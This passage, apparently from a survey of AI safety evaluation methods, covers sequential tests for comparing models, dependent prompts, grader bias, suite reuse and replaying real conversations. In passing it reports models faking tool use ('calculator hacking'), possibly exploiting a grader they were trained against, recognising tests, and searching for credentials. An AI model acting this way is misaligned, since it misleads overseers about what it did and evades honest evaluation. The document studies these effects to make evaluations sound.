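Developers could produce the missing evidence with little extra work, because they already have graded responses from successive models, sorted by type of harm. They could replay these responses in random order, with a stopping rule and margins chosen in advance. Publishing the number of items used in each category, including for model pairs where the test reached no verdict, would show how much of the 37% saving carries over to safety evaluations.

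## When items are not independent draws

The error guarantee of a sequential test requires that, if the candidate is no safer than the baseline, the next paired difference does not favour the candidate on average, whatever the earlier results were. Evaluation suites often violate this condition because they contain related prompts, list prompts in sorted order, rely on imperfect graders and are reused for many models. Some of these problems let too many unsafe candidates pass, while others only make the test longer.

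| Source of the problem | Breaks the error guarantee | Only makes the test longer |
|---|---|---|
| Related prompts | Betting on every variant as if it were new | Running many variants but betting once per family |
| Repeated responses | Counting each response as a new item | Repeating items when new ones are available |
| Item order | Running categories one after another | Starting with items that both models pass |
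| Grader | Errors that favour the candidate | Errors equally common for both models |
| Reused suite | Tuning the candidate on the items that decide its release | Raising the threshold to allow for several candidates |

### Prompts that come in families

The safety suite that Chen and colleagues used for their Thomson models has 11,167 cases but only 3,867 prompt families. The other 7,300 cases are variants of a base prompt, such as the same request inside a jailbreak template or in Base64 encoding. A model that refuses the base prompt will often refuse its variants for the same reason. So if the candidate has just done better than the baseline on a base prompt, it will probably do better on the variants too, even if the two models are equally safe overall.

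Exact copies show how much dependence between items can raise the error rate. Suppose a suite contains every prompt three times, both models answer the copies identically, and the evaluator runs the copies one after another. Each result then multiplies the evidence three times, so the evidence is the cube of its correct value and crosses the threshold of 20 when the correct value is only 2.7. By Ville's inequality, the correct value for two equally safe models can reach 2.7 with a probability of up to 1/2.7, so the error bound rises from 5% to about 37%. The actual error rate is somewhat lower, because the evidence moves in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold. With λ = 0.59 and no limit on the number of items, three favourable prompts in a row would be enough to pass, and about 28% of equally safe candidates would do so eventually.

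Variants are usually similar rather than identical. The standard correction, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to safety prompts, divides the number of items by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the family size and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. When families differ in size, m is the size of the family that the average case belongs to, which is about 3.9 in the Thomson suite. If the paired differences within a family had a correlation of 0.5, the 11,167 cases would carry as much information as about 4,500 independent ones.

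Adding variants does little to reduce the standard error when most of the variation is between families. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, has 100 problem templates with 20 versions of each. Differences between templates account for 93% of the variance in a model's score. Even unlimited versions of each template would reduce the standard error by at most another 3.4%, while halving it would take about 400 templates.

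An evaluator can start looking for related items in the record of how the developers built the suite. *HarnessSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, has 328 cases that its developers expanded from 79 designs. But family labels can miss some connections. Chen and colleagues count all 450 prompts from *XSTest* (2023) as separate families, although 200 of them are minimal edits of other prompts, such as replacing "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". A search for similar wording would find most of these pairs.

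The evaluator can measure the effect of dependence between items on recorded results by computing a bootstrap interval twice, once resampling single items and once resampling whole families of related items. The Python library *evalci* (2026) supports the second kind. If the family-based interval is 1.5 times as wide as the item-based one, the suite provides less than half as much information as the same number of independent items would.

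To handle dependent items, the evaluator can draw whole families of variants at random and bet once per family. They average the paired differences in the family and multiply the evidence by 1 + λd, where d is that average. For example, if a family has six variants, and only the baseline fails on two of them and only the candidate fails on one, then d = (2 − 1)/6 = 1/6. The guarantee holds however strongly the variants in a family depend on each other, as long as the families are independent.

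Betting once per family requires few extra pairs if the evaluator chooses the number of variants sensibly. If the three variants in each family are exact copies, the four-category example still needs 207 families, so one randomly chosen variant per family gives the same evidence as all three with a third as many pairs. If the variants are completely unrelated, betting once per family takes about 275 pairs instead of 207.

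Averaging within families also changes how much each case counts. In the Thomson suite's category for harmful content and misuse, 590 of the 1,240 families (48%) have six cases each, and together they contain 84% of the cases. Weighting families equally instead of cases could therefore change the verdict. An evaluator who wants every case to count equally can make λ proportional to each family's size.

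Evaluators who want intervals instead of a betting test can use the confidence sequences derived in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026), which count families rather than rows. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) notes that the researcher computes the usual estimate and clustered standard error and changes only the critical value. But the guarantee is approximate and requires many families. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small. The seven categories in *HarnessSafe* average only 11 designs each, so the betting test is safer there.

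### A verdict on the suite or on prompts like these

An evaluator can make a claim about the prompts in the suite or about a wider population of prompts they represent. The two claims need different calculations, because an evaluator who has run every prompt in the suite may still know little about other prompts.

When testing a claim about the suite, the evaluator must account for the items already used. Suppose a suite has two items, one favouring the candidate and one favouring the baseline, so that Δ = 0. The evaluator bets nothing on the first item. If that item favours the baseline, the second must favour the candidate, so the evaluator can stake everything on it and double the evidence. If the first item favours the candidate, the evaluator bets nothing on the second. The final evidence is 2 half of the time and 1 otherwise, so it averages 1.5, which is above the maximum of 1 for a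 fair game.

The correction is to compare each result with the average that the remaining items would have if the null hypothesis were true. If the differences so far add up to S after t of N items, the remaining items must average at most −S/(N − t) for Δ to be zero or less. The factor therefore becomes

1 + λ(D + S/(N − t)),

with λ small enough to keep it from becoming negative. If the candidate is nine items ahead with 100 left, the remaining items would have to average −0.09. Even an item on which the models do equally well then raises the evidence, by about 5% at λ = 0.59. If fewer than nine items are left, the candidate's lead is certain, apart from any randomness in the responses and grades.

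A claim about the wider population doesn't need this correction if the suite's prompts are themselves independent draws from that population. Running them in random order without repeats then gives independent draws, and the ordinary betting test applies until the suite runs out. Repeating a prompt adds no new information about the population and causes the same problem as including exact copies of it.

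*CELEUS* takes a different route, because it deliberately selects informative items. It first computes an interval for the whole pool, then widens it on each side to cover the population. For paired differences, the extra width is

2√(log(2/α₂)/(2N)),

where α₂ is the part of the error level set aside for this step. N is the size of the pool, so running more of its items doesn't make this term smaller. With α₂ = 0.025 and 3,867 independent families, the extra width is 0.048, slightly more than the entire gap in the four-category example. The formula is cautious because it ignores how rarely the models differ. With the example's standard deviation, a normal approximation would give about 0.010.

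Both routes assume that the suite is a random sample from a defined population, but people usually write or hand-pick safety prompts. Generalizing beyond the suite therefore also requires an argument that the prompts are representative, which no stopping rule can provide.

### Repeating a response or the whole benchmark

Models can respond differently to the same prompt, and this noise can reverse a comparison. Latif and colleagues evaluated the same saved models twice with the same recorded settings and greedy decoding, which is meant to make responses repeatable. One retrained model's unsafe rate was 3.0 points above the original model's in one run and 5.5 points below it in the other. For their main comparison, they therefore generated eight responses to each of 200 prompts, averaged the results for each prompt, and resampled whole prompts to compute intervals.

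Repeating a prompt reduces only the noise from random variation in responses. Suppose half of the variance in D comes from this variation and half from differences between prompts. Sampling eight responses per prompt then reduces the variance of the average by 44%. Running eight times as many prompts once each would reduce it by 87.5% with the same number of calls. Treating the eight responses as separate items would invalidate the error guarantee, just as treating variants as separate items does.

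*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a published evaluation of Claude 2, in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts. Four prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%, based on 328 prompts rather than 1,640 responses. The share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users encounter, cannot be calculated from the published figures.

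For a claim about a fixed suite, however, the evaluator needs repeated responses once every item has been run. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this case called BB-EDGE, which runs every model on the whole benchmark, updates the evidence, and repeats until the evidence is strong enough.

Before starting, the evaluator divides the benchmark into blocks, such as one per multi-turn conversation. Results within a block may depend on each other in any way, because only the block's average is used to calculate the evidence. The stake on each block must be proportional to the block's share of the benchmark, for the same reason that an evaluator must not raise λ for the candidate's best category.

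Gao and colleagues compared ten models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After two complete runs, BB-EDGE had established which model was better in 41 of 45 pairs. The fastest alternative with the same kind of guarantee took six runs, or 79,140 responses. BB-EDGE therefore needed a third as many responses as that method, but still twice as many as an ordinary leaderboard, which runs the benchmark once. However, in 9 of 20 single runs, the ranking differed from the one based on all 20, always because three closely matched models changed places.

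They also adapted an e-process that treats items as independent draws. In simulations, it stayed within its error level when the items were independent. It could falsely indicate an advantage when the models had opposite strengths on different items or when results within a block were related. BB-EDGE stayed within its error level in all these settings.

The method assumes that complete runs are independent and that blocks are independent within a run. Gao and colleagues warn that different random seeds don't guarantee independence if runs share a cache, the state of the provider's system or a source of randomness in the grader. Evaluators can't check the assumption from the scores alone. If they doubt that the blocks are independent, they can treat each complete run as one block, but this is much slower. On ACEBench, a test of tool use, BB-EDGE identified the four best models after four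 runs, while the one-block version had not done so after 20.

BB-EDGE's verdict applies only to the benchmark itself. With a small, carefully designed suite such as ODCV-Bench, an evaluator may not be able to justify a stronger claim.

### Running items in file order

Suite files are often sorted by category or source, so a sequential test that takes items in file order may stop before it reaches those on which the candidate is worse. The Thomson results illustrate this risk with Snowdon, a version of Qwen3.5-397B that Chen and colleagues retrained to change its values. Snowdon passed all 450 *XSTest* prompts without using reasoning, while the original passed 97.78%. But over the whole suite, Snowdon passed only 78.82% of cases, while the original passed 93.55%.

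Suppose an evaluator treats Snowdon as the candidate and starts with the *XSTest* prompts. The original fails on ten of them and Snowdon on none, so every disagreement favours the candidate. With λ = 0.59, the evidence passes 20 at the seventh disagreement, and the evaluator approves a model that is almost 15 points less safe on the whole suite. This would happen every time, because the order is not random.

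When the suite and the responses are fixed, the probability in the guarantee comes only from random selection. The evaluator should therefore shuffle the families before the test and keep each family's variants together. If the library is sorted by category, it is enough to draw each item's category at random and shuffle within the categories. Random order also limits the harm from overlooked families in a short test. Among 207 cases drawn at random from the Thomson suite, only about six pairs would share a family.

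An evaluator can check old results for an order effect by replaying them in many random orders. If the file order leads to a different verdict from most of the shuffled orders, the original verdict is unreliable. For a new test, the evaluator should fix and record the random seed in advance, because reshuffling after a disappointing result gives the candidate another chance to pass.

### Graders that drift or favour one model

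A sequential test limits errors in the graded results, but the grades themselves can be wrong. If a grader catches a share s of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, a model with a true failure rate of p has a measured rate of

f + (s − f)p.

When s and f are the same for both models, the measured gap is (s − f) times the true gap. It is smaller but has the right sign, as long as the grader flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones. When s or f differs between the models, the measured gap can have the wrong sign. The table assumes that the grader never flags a harmless response.

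| Effect | True failures, baseline and candidate | Share caught | Measured failures | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks a gap | 14%, 9.4% | 80%, 80% | 11.2%, 7.5% | +0.046 | +0.037 |
| Creates a gap | 10%, 10% | 90%, 60% | 9%, 6% | 0 | +0.03 |
| Hides a deterioration | 10%, 15% | 90%, 60% | 9%, 9% | −0.05 | 0 |

The error in the first row only increases the number of items needed. If the grader misses failures at random, it sometimes misses only one of the two failures when both models fail the same item. This creates false disagreements, and the betting test then needs about 375 pairs instead of 207. With the error in the second row, adding items makes the evaluator increasingly confident in an improvement that does not exist.

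When failures are rare, a grader's false alarms matter more than the failures it misses. Suppose both models fail on 5% of weapons items, and the grader wrongly flags 2% of the baseline's harmless responses but none of the candidate's. The candidate then looks 1.9 percentage points safer. To produce the same gap, the grader would have to miss 38% of the candidate's failures and none of the baseline's.

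A grader is particularly likely to favour a candidate that learned from it. Latif and colleagues used the same Claude Opus model to reward a model during safety training and to grade it in the final test, so the trained model could have learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. They list independent and human grading as future work. GLM-5.2 was one of the models tested in the Thomson suite, but it also generated about two thirds of the base prompts and graded every response once. Chen and colleagues warn about this overlap, and they did not calibrate the grades against human judgements.

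The way an evaluation handles missing answers can also favour one model. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model in Latif and colleagues' study, gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the *AILuminate* prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower its failure rate to 11.7%.

Graders can also change during a test, for example when a provider updates the model behind them. If one version grades the baseline's responses and another grades the candidate's, the difference between versions becomes part of the measured gap. The evaluator can prevent this by saving all responses and having one fixed version grade each pair together, in random order and without the models' names. Chen and colleagues saved the responses before grading them with fixed settings. If the grader might still change, the evaluator can regularly regrade a small set of old responses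 to check whether the grades stay the same.

Errors shared across items are harder to detect. A grader that misclassifies harmful role-play as harmless fiction will do so in many families, so betting once per family does not help. Automated tests can find some of these faults by changing a response in ways that should affect its grade predictably. *SANE* (2026) designs such tests for individual graders. It produced 31 kinds of test that revealed a fault, compared with 10 for another tool, JRH. It found faults in every grader it examined, including one for toxicity. These tests can reveal a grader's weakness, but they don't measure how much it changes the gap between two particular models.

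To measure that, people have to regrade a random sample of each model's responses. Their grades can also enter the test directly. If people check each pair of responses with probability h, the evaluator replaces D with

automated D + (human D − automated D)/h

on checked items and uses the automated D on the rest. The average is then the gap according to the human graders, however biased the automated grader is. But a single correction can be very large, so λ has to be small: at most 1/3 if people check half of the pairs, and about 0.05 if they check a tenth. Human checks therefore protect the guarantee at the price of a longer test.

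### One suite for many candidates

Developers often test several candidates and release the one with the best result. Each extra candidate adds a chance of a false approval, just as each extra category adds a chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction controls this risk too, raising the threshold from 20 to 200 for ten candidates. It remains valid even if all ten are tested on the same items, provided the developer chose all ten before seeing any results.

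The winner's measured improvement also tends to be exaggerated. According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), the expected exaggeration on fresh items is

(1 − h²) σ κ_K.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gaps, h² is the share of the variance in those gaps due to real differences, and κ_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal values, about 1.54 for ten candidates. If ten equally safe candidates each run on 400 pairs with the example's variance and independent errors, the one with the best measured gap will appear about two points safer than it is.

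Selection becomes harder to correct when developers use the results to build the next candidate. A candidate that has learned the suite's prompts will do better on them than on similar new ones, and reshuffling the prompts or using a stricter stopping rule cannot remove this advantage. Latif and colleagues acknowledge a mild version of this problem. They kept their 200 test prompts out of training but had already checked earlier experimental models on them.

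In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of using the same items to choose a winner and to report its score. They used two automated methods to search for better prompts for eleven models on law and mathematics questions. The winning prompt's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above a common reference, depending on the subject and the search method. When the prompts came from random search, the difference between the winning prompt's score and the default prompt's had the right sign in only 21 of 44 mathematics comparisons and 15 of 44 law comparisons.

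Some of that excess may be real, however. The reference is an average over the shortlisted prompts, and a prompt that scores five points higher gets only about 5% more weight in it, so a truly better prompt would also score above the reference. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the excess can reflect both estimation error and a difference between reporting rules.

Their own method freezes the shortlist and repeatedly splits a separate set of items in two, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them. It gave the right direction in 42 of 44 random-search comparisons in each subject. A simpler version is enough for a single release decision. The developer chooses one candidate using development items, freezes it and then tests it on new items.

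Detailed feedback makes a reused suite unreliable sooner. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied how many items a benchmark needs to keep tracking the best score while developers adapt to its results. With a fixed number of criteria, the required number of items grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is roughly proportional to that logarithm, the required number of items grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 then multiplies the required items by ten, compared with two when the number of criteria is fixed.

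They also attacked four existing benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models. When the attacker saw the overall score only if it set a new record, the final combination ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out items in 49% of trials on average. When the attacker saw results by task for every submission that no earlier submission had beaten on all tasks, this happened in 95% of trials.

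These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. They cite studies that found reuse did little harm in image-recognition benchmarks and in more than a hundred machine-learning competitions. But those competitions mostly rewarded a single score, while safety reports give results for many categories. These category results help the public judge a release, so evaluators should publish them for items they are ready to retire and keep the items for the next decision private.

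An evaluator can detect overuse by comparing the candidate's advantage on old items with its advantage on new items of the same kind. Sequential testing makes it easier to keep fresh items in reserve, because most tests stop before using the whole suite. If each test uses 207 families on average, a suite of 3,867 independent families could support about 18 release decisions without reusing a family.

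## When the mix of categories changes or is wrong

An overall verdict applies only to the mix of prompts used to reach it. A suite can contain harms in different proportions from real use, real use can change over time, and the prompts in a category can differ from what people write. Reweighting the categories corrects the first problem, and also the second if the evaluator knows the new proportions. It cannot correct the third, because the measured differences between the models within each category are then wrong. Sampling recent conversations helps with all three but misses harms too rare to appear in ordinary traffic.

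### What new weights can correct

In the variant of the four-category example with a weapons regression, the gaps are +0.04 for self-harm, +0.08 for cyber misuse, −0.03 for weapons and +0.06 for harassment. If weapons has weight x and the other categories share the rest in their original proportions, the overall gap is

Δ = 0.0575 − 0.0875x.

At the original weapons weight of x = 0.2, Δ is +0.040. It reaches zero when x is about 0.66, so the candidate is safer overall below that weight and less safe above it. The test becomes long well before x reaches that value. Sampling by weight takes at least 310 pairs when x is 0.2, about 2,250 at 0.5 and 16,000 at 0.6.

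An evaluator can check how wrong the weights could be without changing the verdict. The total variation distance between two weightings is the share of weight that would have to move between categories to turn one into the other. Switching weightings changes the overall gap by at most this distance multiplied by the difference between the largest and smallest category gaps. In the variant, those two category gaps differ by 0.11, so the candidate stays safer as long as less than 36% of the weight moves. If a candidate had improved about equally in every category, even large errors in the weights would barely change the overall gap.

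If the suite has the wrong proportions, the evaluator can correct them with importance weighting. A shift during the test is harder to handle. If the evaluator takes items from live traffic without labelling them by category, the average paired difference changes with the mix, and evidence of 20 shows only that the candidate was safer under at least one of the mixes that occurred. A result from a month with few weapons requests therefore does not show that the candidate will be safer in a later month with many.

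### Prompts unlike real ones

Suppose all the weapons items in a suite name the weapon openly. The candidate has learned to refuse such requests, so its gap on them is +0.02, but its gap on disguised requests is −0.03. If people disguise 90% of real weapons requests, the true weapons gap is −0.025. Changing the category's weight changes how much the measured +0.02 counts, but cannot make it negative. If the suite contains at least some disguised requests, the evaluator can split the category in two and weight each part separately. Otherwise, someone has to write or collect new items.

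*Intent Laundering* (2026) points to this problem in AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. Their most frequent words and phrases include unusually many openly alarming ones, such as "commit identity theft". According to the paper, even unskilled attackers rarely write this way. Word counts alone don't measure how much a comparison between two models would change, but a candidate trained to react to such phrases would probably look safer on these collections than it would be in use.

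### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested an alternative at OpenAI. They picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and kept only the conversation up to and including each message (the prefix). The candidate wrote the next response, and automated graders checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment, help with violent crime, inventing facts and lying about the use of tools. After the candidate's release, the same graders checked its real conversations so that the researchers could compare forecasts with outcomes.

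The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. It included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and it excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. The results therefore describe only this part of ChatGPT's traffic.

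Williams and colleagues compared these replays with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Those prompts cover nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons across three releases. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common.

| Change in the real rate | Comparisons | Replays correct | Challenging prompts correct |
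|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

Across all 20 categories, replays predicted the direction of the larger changes 84% of the time. For example, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate for help with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on challenging prompts, which suggests a regression. But in real use the rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses, and the replays had predicted a fall.

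The difference between 92% and 54% comes from only five comparisons, and three of them concern extremism. No model failed on the challenging prompts for extremism, so those prompts could not indicate a direction. Without that category, the replays were right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven. An evaluator also cannot know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. The study is good evidence that representative conversations help with forecasting, but weaker evidence of how much better they are than challenging prompts.

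Models are also less likely to recognize replays as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the items in each group of traditional evaluations. This is another way that test items can differ from real prompts, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

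### Where the forecasts failed

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they improved the method after the model's release. They compared the forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. Forecasts from replays were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). Those 11 included 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold and 3 of the other 9, where assuming no change was already nearly right.

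Replays also gave better rate estimates than the challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers corrected an error in the challenging-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmatory.

The largest forecasting error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer forecast. Such a large error was unusual, as OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts.

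To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond to conversation prefixes from its own deployment. These conversations came from the right period and the right model, so any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that their software for generating responses differed from the production software, and say they have since fixed this.

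Faults in the environment matter less when an evaluator compares two models, provided the faults affect both equally. That assumption is reasonable for plain conversation but risky for tool use, because the two models may use tools differently.

### Comparing models on recent traffic

In a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, though the reverse was true for the categories with the largest changes. OpenAI also updated its system prompts during these periods, so changes in what people asked explain only part of the variation. Comparing the old model's rate last month with the new model's rate this month could easily lead to the wrong conclusion. Giving both models the same conversations avoids this problem, and Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent ones available.

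OpenAI made such a paired comparison before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continued the same 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. Even if no task led to a flag for both models, a betting test with λ set in advance at 0.3 would have ended with evidence above 1,000. This calculation treats the tasks as independent, although some probably came from the same projects.

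Another weakness of the comparison is that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI repeated the analysis without the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The overall improvement also hid a regression in one category, because Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

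Outside evaluators usually have no access to recent traffic. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. When they replayed 100,000 of these conversations, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data, and they identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. This is better than chance but too unreliable to decide a release, so regulators who want an independent verdict would need access to recent conversations or a way to have their tests run on them.

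### Items chosen because the baseline failed

Developers often build suites from known failures. If those are the baseline's failures, the comparison favours the candidate, because the suite leaves out the items that only the candidate fails. In the variant with the weapons regression, the baseline fails on 5% of weapons items, and the candidate fails on 80% of those (4% of all weapons items). An evaluator who tests only the items that the baseline fails therefore finds a gap of +0.20 in the candidate's favour, although the candidate fails more often in the whole category.

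The evaluator would find the same +0.20 even without a regression. Because no result can favour the baseline, the evidence never falls, and with λ = 0.59 it passes 20 after about 35 items on average.

This calculation assumes that the models respond the same way each time. If responses vary, rerunning the baseline removes the part of the bias that comes from chance, since the baseline will pass some items it failed before, but the kinds of items it tends to fail will still be overrepresented.

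Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this effect in language tests. They filtered out the items that were easy for a chosen model, the adversary, and repeated this with 18 different adversaries. The ranking of models could depend heavily on which adversary was used. In smaller experiments with items that people had written to make a particular model fail, stronger adversaries lowered scores in general but lowered the adversary's own score disproportionately.

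The filtering also selected too many items whose correct label was disputed. Selecting safety failures can similarly concentrate a grader's mistakes. Suppose a baseline fails on 5% of items, and the grader catches all these failures but also wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses. Then about 28% of the flagged responses are false alarms, and a suite built from the flagged items would partly measure which model avoids being wrongly flagged.

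Scores on such suites have no absolute meaning either. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that if a model makes any errors, someone can build a test on which it scores zero. The paper treats relative comparisons as a largely separate issue.

Selecting prompts from past failures does not always favour the newer model. Apart from extremism, the challenging prompts gave the wrong direction for three of the large changes in the OpenAI study. In two of these, they made the new model look worse than it turned out to be.

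An evaluator can reduce the bias by searching equally hard for failures in both models. If responses are repeatable, keeping every item that at least one model fails preserves the sign of the gap, because the discarded items all have a paired difference of zero. In the weapons variant, the kept items are 9% of the total, and the gap on them is −0.03/0.09 = −0.33. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests of Astra are fairer in this respect than its fixed jailbreak prompts, because the attackers adapt to the responses of the model they are attacking.

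### Requiring one verdict under several mixes

When the right category weights are uncertain, the evaluator can require the candidate to improve on the baseline under each of several plausible weightings. Because the candidate must pass every test, the intersection-union argument allows each one to be run at the full error level α.

All the tests can share one stream of items, but no single set of sampling shares suits every weighting. Hait proves that for two weightings, the smallest achievable value of the largest ratio q_j/w_j is 1 plus their total variation distance. The developer's weights in the example are (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and the regulator's are (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1). Half of the weight would have to move to turn one into the other, so the smallest possible ratio is 1.5. To achieve it, the evaluator takes the larger of the two weights in each category and rescales the results to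 sum to 1:

(0.4, 0.3, 0.7, 0.1)/1.5 ≈ (0.27, 0.20, 0.47, 0.07).

Without a margin, λ must then stay below 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

With these shares, showing that the original candidate is an improvement under both weightings takes a minimum of about 920 pairs. The regulator's weighting alone would need about 830 pairs when sampling by weight, so adding the developer's weighting requires only about 90 more. Most of the pairs are needed for the regulator's weighting because its gap is smaller relative to the variation in the results.

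For more than two weightings, the smallest possible ratio is the sum, over all categories, of the largest weight that any of the weightings gives each category. It was 1.43 for the three weightings in Hait's replay of benchmark answers. With sampling shares that minimized variance, ratios were as high as 2.8, and reaching a verdict under all three weightings took a median of 405 pairs. Keeping the ratio at 1.43 reduced the median to 285.

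If the evaluator instead combines separate intervals for the categories, the best way to divide the items is to optimize for a single blend of the weightings. In a simulation with three weightings, Hait found that this blend was about 72% of one and 28% of another, while the third had practically no influence. The widest of the three intervals was about 7% narrower than the widest under the best design for any single weighting.

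The evaluator must choose the list of mixes before the test, and Hait's method has no rule for how wide the list should be. In the weapons variant, the candidate would pass if the list covered weapons weights from 0.2 to 0.5, with the other categories in their original proportions, but would fail if the list also included 0.7. A wider list also delays the verdict, so the evaluator should include only mixes that could plausibly occur or that an affected group could reasonably defend.

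### When the suite changes during a test

Evaluators revise suites when prompts leak, graders improve or new harms appear. Evidence collected before a revision concerns only the old suite. Suppose that evidence is 8 and the evidence from the new items alone is 3. The product, 24, is above the threshold, but it supports only the claim that the candidate is safer on at least one of the two versions of the suite. If the old items were unrealistic, that claim is of little use, and the evaluator should restart the evidence at 1.

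Restarting can also be abused. A developer who can revise the suite whenever the evidence looks poor gets a new 5% chance of a false approval each time. Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one false approval could reach about 23%. The evaluator can keep the total chance at or below 5%, however many revisions there are, by dividing the error level among the versions in advance, with a threshold of 40 for the first version that doubles for each later one.

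Both models have to answer the new prompts, but the evaluator can keep responses to unchanged prompts and regrade them if the graders have changed. The new test can safely use these old responses only if their results did not influence the revision. Removing prompts because the candidate had failed them would bias the comparison in the same way as choosing prompts because the baseline had failed them. Revising suites on a fixed schedule, between release decisions, avoids most of these problems.

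### The case for adversarial suites

Ordinary traffic contains few severe failures. OpenAI says its replay experiments are limited to failures that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

Comparing models takes many conversations even for harms above that limit. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the rate of help with violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 responses. Establishing such an improvement with paired conversations would take about 56,000 pairs on average if the new model failed only where the old one did, and about 300,000 if the two models never failed on the same conversation. Prompts designed to provoke failures can reduce this to a few hundred calls.

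Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards. The results still reflect real use, but how much this reduces the variance depends on how well the evaluator can identify risky conversations. Suppose 90% of the disagreements between the models occur in 1% of conversations, and the evaluator can recognize these beforehand. The best design takes about 23% of its sample from that 1% and reduces the variance about sixfold. The other disagreements limit the reduction because they are scattered across the remaining 99% of conversations. This sampling also cannot reveal failures that depend on a new ability if no earlier user had reason to ask for it.

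Adversarial suites can include such cases before anyone encounters them in use. They can also help developers make models safer. OpenAI reports that after incidents with a model built for long tasks, it turned the failures into tests, and that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. OpenAI also strengthened its monitoring and the model's training, so the improvement may not be due to the tests alone.

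The two kinds of test therefore suit different parts of a release decision. Recent traffic is better for supporting claims about common harms and for setting weights that reflect use. An adversarial suite is the only practical choice for rare and catastrophic harms, provided that the people who write it search equally hard for failures in both models. The evaluator should give each test its own verdict and margin. Averaging the results would mix failures per typical conversation with failures per deliberate attack, and the average would depend mostly on how many attacks the evaluator had included.
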